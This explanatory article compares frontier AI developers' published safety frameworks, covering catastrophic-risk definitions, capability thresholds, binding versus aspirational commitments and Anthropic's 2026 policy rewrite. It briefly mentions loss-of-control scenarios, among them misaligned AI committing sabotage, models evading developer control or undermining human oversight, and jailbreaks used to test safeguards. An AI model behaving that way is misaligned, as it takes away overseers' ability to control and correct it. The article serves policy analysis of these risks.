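# Catastrophic-risk prevention as a stated priority of AI developers

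## What AI developers' safety frameworks are and where they came from

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company explains how it will test whether its models could cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if it finds that they could. Most companies that write them are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

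These policies mostly deal with catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on the largest scale, which is a much narrower subject than AI safety in general. When Anthropic (2023) announced its first policy, it described such risks as those "where an AI model directly causes large scale devastation", either because someone misuses the model, for instance to make a biological weapon, or because the model acts on its own against its designers' intent. Each company and each law defines catastrophic risk somewhat differently.

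### An if-then promise

The core of a framework is a rule that if a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place before releasing the model or training it further. X is a capability threshold, a written description of a level of ability. Y can be anything that makes harm less likely, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, limiting who gets access, monitoring use, or protecting the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters.

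METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives an early worked example. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would then need to ensure that (a) no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, and (b) no malicious actor could steal the model's weights. If it could not ensure (a), it would have to keep the model out of use, even by its own staff. If it could not ensure (b), it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough. If it could ensure both, it could keep offering the model, which matters because the same abilities would probably help medical research.

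OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one threshold for safeguards before release and another for safeguards during development. A model that reaches the first, called High, could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches the second, called Critical, could open unprecedented routes to harm, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

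METR also had a political reason for the conditional form. People who want a moratorium on AI and people who think it is too early to worry can both accept a policy that halts development only if tests find a dangerous ability. Such a policy works only if the tests are accurate. METR called the science of these tests very new and was not sure that anyone could build tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it revised its text a month after publication because readers worried that it was presenting these commitments as a substitute for regulation.

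### Capability, uplift and risk

A capability is something a model can do. Risk is how likely harm is and how bad it would be, which also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to cause harm, whether they can get materials, and what safeguards they face. A very capable model that only a few vetted researchers can use may carry less risk than a weaker one that anyone can download.

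Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model. Suppose that 100 novices attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure, and 4 succeed with books and a search engine, while 10 succeed with help from a new model. The uplift is 6 in 100, and the model's absolute risk, meaning all the risk it poses, reflects that full increase. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the risk that other developers' models already pose. If a rival's model already on sale enables 9 novices to succeed, the new model's marginal risk reflects only the 1 additional success.

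Whether a model crosses a threshold therefore depends heavily on the baseline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the published frameworks, quotes the relevant wording. OpenAI measures its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Against baselines like these, a model's uplift does not shrink just because a rival has released a similar model. Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which is closer to marginal risk.

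A company that withholds a model prevents little harm if an equally able one is freely available, which is a reason to count only the risk that a developer adds to what already exists. But if several developers each measure their risk against the others', each can add a little, and together they can raise the total a long way without any of them crossing a threshold. METR's 2023 proposal already contained a version of this problem. Under it, a developer might in some scenarios keep scaling up its models if it believed that the risks from other companies' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. METR wrote that the developer should then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using this clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

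A company could avoid some of these difficulties by defining its thresholds in terms of risk, for example by capping how much a model may increase the yearly probability of an attack above a certain size. That would be more principled, but nobody can estimate such probabilities reliably, whereas testers can at least measure how a model performs on a set of tasks. Most frameworks therefore use capability thresholds, which means someone still has to infer how dangerous a model is from what it can do.

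### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy on 19 September 2023. METR, which had been consulting with several parties about the idea, published its own account a week later. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that the government was asking companies for their safety policies in the same period. Anthropic welcomed the government's interest in a statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and highlighted its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. OpenAI followed with its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

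That same month, the idea became close to an industry norm, at least on paper. At an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In the text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they chose them, and to assess whether a model had breached them. They also agreed that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

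This last clause is strong, and it applied to companies that had never published anything similar. But the commitments were voluntary, and each signatory set its own thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate". Signatories could also change their approaches later if they explained themselves publicly.

Four more organisations joined later. By March 2025, shortly after the deadline, METR (2025) counted twelve developers with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Elon Musk's xAI, the coding start-up Magic, the Canadian developer Cohere, the South Korean internet company Naver, and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. In December 2025 it counted the same twelve.

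METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the frameworks, named six signatories that had published none by then: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, a mixed result for a commitment with a deadline. Some important developers had never made the commitment. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index*. The 2026 index, which drew on evidence up to 3 June 2026, recorded no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name), and recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

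Nor does having a framework mean the same thing at each of the twelve. METR looked for nine elements in each document as it stood in December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Missing from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
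| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | |
| A procedure for updates | 12 | |

The elements that all twelve share are mostly the easiest to promise. Cohere's document has neither thresholds nor conditions for halting anything, so it contains little of the if-then logic described above. A count of shared elements also doesn't show how firm each commitment is, and it goes out of date quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, up to 3.4, including the complete rewrite of February 2026.

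### From voluntary policy to partial legal duty

Since January 2026, a Californian law, SB 53, has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework. This duty applies to companies that have used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, or have begun such a training run, and that took in more than $500 million in the previous year. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies mitigations, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights, responds to safety incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days.

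California's law also requires a developer to comply with the framework it wrote. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, puts the maximum fine for breaking one's own framework at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for even the smallest company covered. The law does not say where the thresholds should lie, so a developer in effect writes its own rule, and a vague rule is harder to break than a precise one. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Bloomberg Government that the companies concerned were "basically already doing these things" (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025).

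The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act places safety duties on companies that have used 10^25 operations or more to train a model deployed in the EU, and its Code of Practice gives them a way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined and has to show compliance by other means. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signatories must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and must judge whether the risks are acceptable before proceeding with development or deployment. The Code has applied to signatories since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's law but requires more detailed frameworks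 and gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident.

As a result, a company may now have two documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond the law. A regulator may therefore be able to enforce only part of what the company says it does.

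### What could show that the priority is real

A company can publish a safety framework because it fears catastrophe, because a law requires one, or because its rivals have one. The Future of Life Institute concluded that stated commitments were an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, because their leaders' reassuring messages diverged so far from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This is a severe judgement from an advocacy group, and checking it takes several kinds of evidence because a framework's if-then promise can fail at several points.

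The policy texts can show whether a promise is specific enough that a violation would be identifiable, and comparing versions can show whether the promise has weakened. Trials with human participants provide evidence on whether the danger exists by measuring how much further novices get with a model than without one. Tests of the models can show whether a developer's checks are thorough enough to detect that a threshold is near. Outsiders test whether the safeguards work against someone trying to get past them by attempting jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help it should refuse.

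The record of decisions is probably the strongest evidence, because it includes cases where keeping a promise went against the company's interests. In those cases, the company may have delayed a release or rewritten the policy instead. A release that went ahead on schedule proves little by itself, since the tests may have found nothing. Outside ratings, audits and testimony from employees can reveal some of what companies leave out of their own accounts, though raters depend heavily on what companies disclose and an employee sees only part of a company. Measurements of speed address a different worry, that a developer could keep every promise while its models gain dangerous abilities faster than anyone can build safeguards for them.

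## How developers define catastrophic risk

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all promise to guard against catastrophe, but they define it differently. Only OpenAI's main safety policy currently includes figures in its definition.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, sets the highest threshold for catastrophic risk, at least on paper. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms that advanced AI could do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term in its plain meaning rather than a statutory one, and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. The threshold seems somewhat lower in one footnote, where Anthropic explains that the novel weapons it worries about could cause events as bad as COVID-19 or worse. COVID-19 killed millions of people without threatening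 humanity's existence.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the central term is "severe harm", which OpenAI sets at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The economic figure goes back to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, where it stood beside the death or severe harm of "many individuals". OpenAI tracks a capability, meaning that it tests for it and prepares safeguards in advance, if the risk meets five criteria:

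- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the size given above.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill, using tools such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it from following.

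This test excludes harms that build up over a decade, unless they cannot be remedied, and harms of any size that nobody knows how to measure.

OpenAI drew partly on Meta for this list of criteria. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), uses four of them and leaves out measurability. However, Meta must be able to simulate the scenario, which is nearly the same requirement. The framework defines an outcome as catastrophic if it has "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". It sets no numerical threshold, and some of the outcomes it lists sound milder, such as a cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss".

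Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also contains no figures. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimal set of abilities a model would need for that. It calls these sets Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.1, from April, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". The distinction matters because only a model at a critical level needs a safety case (a reviewable argument that its risks are acceptably low), but Google defines neither "significant" nor "severe".

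xAI has used three definitions in under a year. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August, it concentrated on malicious uses that risked more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. In December it adopted California's definition and quoted it in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). The current text, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), dates from 30 June and contains no figures for deaths or damage. xAI now writes of "severe or systemic harm" to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and mentions severity thresholds without stating them.

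California's SB 53, as xAI quoted it, gives the most exact of these definitions. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 uses the same figures, although Anthropic declines to set a number in its own policy.

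OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy regulators. The risks it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. OpenAI notes there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

### Three invented disasters

Three hypothetical cases show how much the definitions differ. In the first, someone with a little chemistry training makes a toxic agent with a model's expert help and releases it, killing 60 people. In the second, an attacker uses a model to write code that takes a payments network offline for a week, which costs businesses $1.5 billion but kills nobody. In the third, a small group produces a known pathogen with a model's help and spreads it, killing 3,000 people. The definitions apply to risks, not past events, so the question in each case is whether a risk of exactly that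 size would count.

| Definition | 60 deaths, chemical release | $1.5 billion outage | 3,000 deaths, pathogen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, also xAI in December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | No | Unclear |
| Google | Probably, at the lower level | Unclear | Probably |
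| Meta | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| xAI, August 2025 | No | Only as cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | Yes |
| xAI, June 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |

The outage doesn't meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, even though the losses exceed $1 billion. A human directed the attack, so the model didn't act without meaningful oversight, and it is doubtful whether lost business counts as damage to property. If the model had planned and carried out the attack by itself, only the doubt about property would remain. Google's lower level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but not cyberattacks, so no cyber threshold covers an outage that is only "significant".

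The pathogen is hard to classify under Anthropic's definition. Three thousand deaths are nowhere near an existential threat, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about that many people and arguably destabilised global systems. Because the definition relies on the plain meaning of its words, whoever applies it has to decide whether the pathogen qualifies.

These differences matter less than the table suggests, because companies use the size of a harm mostly to decide which subjects to cover, and use capability thresholds to decide when safeguards begin. The size limit matters most when it excludes a whole subject. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry does not include a death toll, so a model that enables a novice to make a known chemical weapon reaches High even if the likely result is 60 deaths rather than thousands.

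### Which dangers the frameworks cover

| Developer | Biological and chemical | Cyber | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Two thresholds | No separate threshold | Sabotage by misaligned AI | One threshold | No separate threshold |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | High and Critical | Under research | High and Critical | Dropped in 2025 |
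| Google | Critical and tracked levels | Critical level | Tracked level | Two critical levels | Exploratory critical level |
| Meta | Three outcomes | Three outcomes | Two outcomes | Part of loss of control | No, though mass scams count under cyber |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a separate domain | Yes |

Google and xAI also include radiological and nuclear weapons in the first of these domains. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks concentrate less on catastrophe and, METR observes, emphasise domain-specific risks.

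Most of the developers describe a lower threshold for biology, reached when a model helps people with modest skills make known weapons. Some add a higher threshold for help with new weapons. Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

| Developer | Known weapons, less skilled people | Novel weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
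| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" |
| Google | "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" | None |
| Meta | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" acquire sufficient scientific capabilities | "meaningfully accelerate the development of a novel biological agent" |
| xAI | None | None |

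All of these phrases leave room for judgement ("significantly", "meaningful", "sufficient"), though some of the surrounding detail is fairly concrete. By a basic technical background, Anthropic means something like an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Its higher threshold describes a well-resourced team that could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by completing the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. Google's threshold requires "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by size, so a model that raised the yearly chance of an attack killing 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points would add 100 expected deaths a year. Google doesn't state how much added harm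 would meet the threshold or describe its reference scenarios.

xAI has moved away from numbers here too. In December 2025 xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. That limit measured how often a model refuses, not what it can do, and xAI tested it on an internal set of questions, but it did at least commit the company to a figure. xAI left it out in June.

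In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities. It rates a model Critical if, without human help, the model could develop working attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers across many well-defended critical systems, or could devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a stated goal. In one of Meta's cyber scenarios, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software at much lower cost or in much less time than a team of human experts, who would need a month or more on average.

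Developers include automated AI research in their lists of catastrophic risks because it could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at up to about five times the cost, or if AI's own contribution plausibly doubles the rate of progress. This progress compounds, so if larger training runs and better algorithms multiply effective computing power by 9 in a normal year, a year at double speed achieves two years of progress and multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

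OpenAI's Critical threshold is a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The baselines differ, but on speed alone Anthropic's threshold looks considerably easier to reach. Google has one level for AI progress that is substantially faster than historical rates and another for a model that can do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

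Loss of control is the least settled domain. Anthropic is concerned with AI systems that have enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. Google applies its tracked level once it cannot rule out a model "significantly undermining human control". Meta looks for the failure of two abilities it relies on now, evaluating a model before deployment and monitoring one in operation. It doesn't try to list the eventual harms, many of which it considers unforeseeable.

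### Why biology comes first

OpenAI prioritises biological tests over chemical ones because biological threats could be more severe. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading after its release, so a small group could cause disproportionate harm. OpenAI justifies its Critical threshold by saying that a new agent with high mortality and easy transmission could kill millions, and that society would have few defences against it. Defenders have better prospects against cyberattacks, and Google cites automated cyber-defence as a reason not to require costlier security for models with dangerous cyber skills.

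A model may also supply the expertise that a would-be biological attacker lacks. Anthropic calls scarce human expertise the primary barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. A would-be nuclear attacker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which no chatbot can provide. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its research list in 2025, citing those physical barriers and the fact that nuclear weapons can't be fully studied outside a classified setting. The case for putting biology first therefore depends on the factual claim that a lack of knowledge and advice holds most attackers back.

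### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI's original framework treated persuasion as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the new criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring for violations after release.

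OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails. The most likely one is severity, since it would be hard to attribute thousands of deaths to a propaganda campaign. Another possibility is "net new", because people ran such campaigns long before 2021.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion needs a response from society but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the company's old Critical threshold, which described content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests. His objection seems right for the extreme case. A model that persuasive could talk people with access to weapons or power grids into misusing them, which would meet OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. OpenAI's argument works better for ordinary influence operations, where monitoring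 accounts after release may well catch more than testing the model beforehand.

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. A model meets Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, though Google calls the threshold exploratory. xAI also now lists manipulation among its four main domains, which it takes from the European Code of Practice.

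OpenAI again addresses influence operations and election interference in the document it wrote for regulators, where it lists them as systemic risks. But it sets no capability tiers for them and still prefers monitoring after deployment to testing beforehand.

### Objections to the catastrophic framing

Critics of the whole approach argue that talk of pandemics draws attention and money away from harms AI already causes, such as fraud, discrimination and damage to users' mental health. The developers reply that the frameworks are only part of their work. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and Meta says its other safety processes address harms that are gradual or partly repairable. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

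The reply is fair but incomplete, because a risk left outside the framework usually loses what makes a framework useful, as persuasion did: a published threshold, a test before release and a rule about what happens next. The criteria also tend to exclude slow disasters. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) examines six dangers, including gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. A slow harm of this kind can meet OpenAI's or Meta's criteria only if it is irremediable.

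A more cynical objection is that developers profit from warning about catastrophe. A company that warns of its product's power also advertises that power, and the safety rules it demands may burden small competitors more than large ones. Anthropic says that whoever decides which developers must submit risk analyses should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work, and California already requires only companies with very large training runs and revenues to publish a framework.

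The charge of marketing is harder to settle, because definitions don't show a developer's motives. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. A company trying to exaggerate the danger would have little reason to publish that. But Anthropic also argues that if responsible developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may be true, but it is also a very convenient belief for a company that wants to keep building.

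The most substantial objection is that practical obstacles stand between a capability and a disaster. Even if a model answers questions about virology brilliantly, an attacker still has to obtain materials, make experiments work, produce enough of the agent and release it without being caught or killed. Meta agrees that the path to a catastrophe is often extremely complex and depends on much besides the model. It says that its scenarios try to cover the whole path, and that it may consider costs, restricted materials and access to laboratories. OpenAI tests for help at five stages, which it calls ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. xAI listed critical steps in its December framework, such as getting around supply controls, and used filters to block help with them.

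Developers do name the steps, but measuring whether a model helps anyone complete them is much harder. Meta's examples of the abilities that would enable a low-skilled group are mostly kinds of knowledge: graduate-level biology and chemistry, specialist expertise, and the ability to summarise technical material for a lay reader. A model could have all of these and still leave a novice unable to do the lab work. Meta also withholds the full list of steps in its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency with security. This caution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether any steps are missing.

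## What the policies commit developers to do

Some promises in the frameworks are firm duties, while others are goals that the company may miss, apply only if competitors behave in a certain way, or are recommendations to the whole industry. If a safeguard never appears, outsiders have clear grounds to complain only if the developer wrote "we will", rather than "we aim to" or "the industry should". In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, turning several firm duties into goals or recommendations, and defended the change with an argument that any other developer could use.

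### Anthropic's promise before the rewrite

In version 2.2 of its policy, effective May 2025, Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Whenever a model was notably more capable than the last fully tested one, Anthropic had to compare it with the policy's capability thresholds. If Anthropic could not show that the model fell well short of a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply the ASL-3 protections, which are safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

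If the required protections weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If the substitutes also fell short, it had to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely. The text was specific enough for an outsider to describe what would violate it.

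The promise was weaker for the higher thresholds, because Anthropic never finished defining the ASL-4 protections they called for. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might also lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

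In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how this exception to the promise to pause grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly for an imminent global catastrophe. The policy's second version widened it to any developer whose unsafeguarded model posed a serious risk. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

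### What changed in 2026

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, 3.4, lists both for each threshold. For help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For novel weapons, it will extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

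The industry recommendation for novel weapons is much more demanding. Even well-funded, well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this probably means security close to SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to stop theft by state-level attackers. Version 2.2 required protection against such attackers at its highest threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic now recommends that protection to the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt it unilaterally. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has also dropped its threshold for models that can do the work of an entry-level researcher, along with its promise to make a written case, once a model reached it, that it had reduced the risks of misaligned AI to acceptable levels.

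The rewrite also added duties, mostly to publish. Every three to six months, Anthropic must issue a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models, and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier reports covered. It must explain whether and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if rivals' models make the marginal risk small. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must provide a separate analysis.

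Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but it doesn't have to achieve its goals. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) listed examples such as unconventional research into much stronger security, a way of finding jailbreaks that outperforms the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, and central records of all critical AI development. It grades its own progress publicly and will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it can't reach it.

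Williams and Freund identify what may be the most important difference between the versions of Anthropic's policy. Under the old version, Anthropic committed to strong future safeguards but could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it commits to weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, which is probably most of the time, the default commitment stands, and since February 2026 that has been the weaker one.

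### When Anthropic would still have to delay

An appendix to the policy sets out three situations in which competitors' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic:

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
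- All relevant competitors are careful. Anthropic has strong evidence that every developer with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.
- One competitor has a better safeguard. If Anthropic could adopt something as good at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to do so, but it needn't delay anything.

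"Highly capable" here covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, so a model that could help people make novel biological weapons, and do nothing else of concern, would trigger neither duty to delay. There is also a large gap between the first two situations, because the appendix requires no delay if a competitor is close behind and has poor safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic knows little about. Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for this situation.

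Anthropic added in April that it could pause in other circumstances, and now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. In July it narrowed, or at least clarified, the trigger. If AI tools double the speed of progress in a period when it would otherwise have halved, the overall pace stays the same. The threshold then isn't met unless the models could also replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. But the duties to delay now depend on a definition that Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

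### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI firmly promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, but it judges for itself which safeguards are sufficient, and those it lists are only examples. For Critical models it went further, writing that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

This commitment is on its face the strictest in any of these policies, but OpenAI itself sets the standard for ending the halt. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, identified Astra as the first model to reach that threshold, in cybersecurity, and described the safeguards it required. OpenAI had announced a rewrite of the framework two weeks earlier but does not appear to have published it by early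 December. This is hard to call a violation, because OpenAI had said only that it expected to update the framework first, not that it would.

OpenAI's clause on competitors is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote. It applies only once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards in that area if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it publicly acknowledges the change, and if it stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to prove it. Anthropic's footnote required only that a rival be on track to pass a threshold, and it set no limit on how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards.

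Google requires a safety case for models at its critical levels, and METR found that Google's framework includes conditions for halting both deployment and development. Alert thresholds warn that a model may be nearing a critical level. According to the framework text quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, reaching one triggers a response plan that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must review and approve, but does not by itself require Google to stop.

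| Promise | Kind |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic 2.2: no training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Firm duty, with an exception for competitors |
| Anthropic 3.4: keep ASL-3 protections or better | Firm duty |
| Anthropic 3.4: Risk Report every three to six months | Firm duty |
| Anthropic 3.4: achieve what the Roadmap sets out | Goal |
| Anthropic 3.4: delay a highly capable model | Depends on competitors |
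| Anthropic 3.4: security near SL4 | Recommendation to the industry |
| OpenAI: sufficient safeguards before a High model's release | Firm duty, adjustable if a competitor lacks them |
| OpenAI: halt development of a Critical model | Firm duty until OpenAI specifies the standard |
| OpenAI: update the framework before any model is Critical | Expectation |
| Google: safety case at a critical level | Firm duty |

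### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's case for the rewrite has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do, not just one.
2. If a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones take the lead and set the pace.
3. A careful developer at the front can do safety research and influence policy, and it loses that ability if it falls behind.
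4. So it should not promise to pause regardless of what others do.

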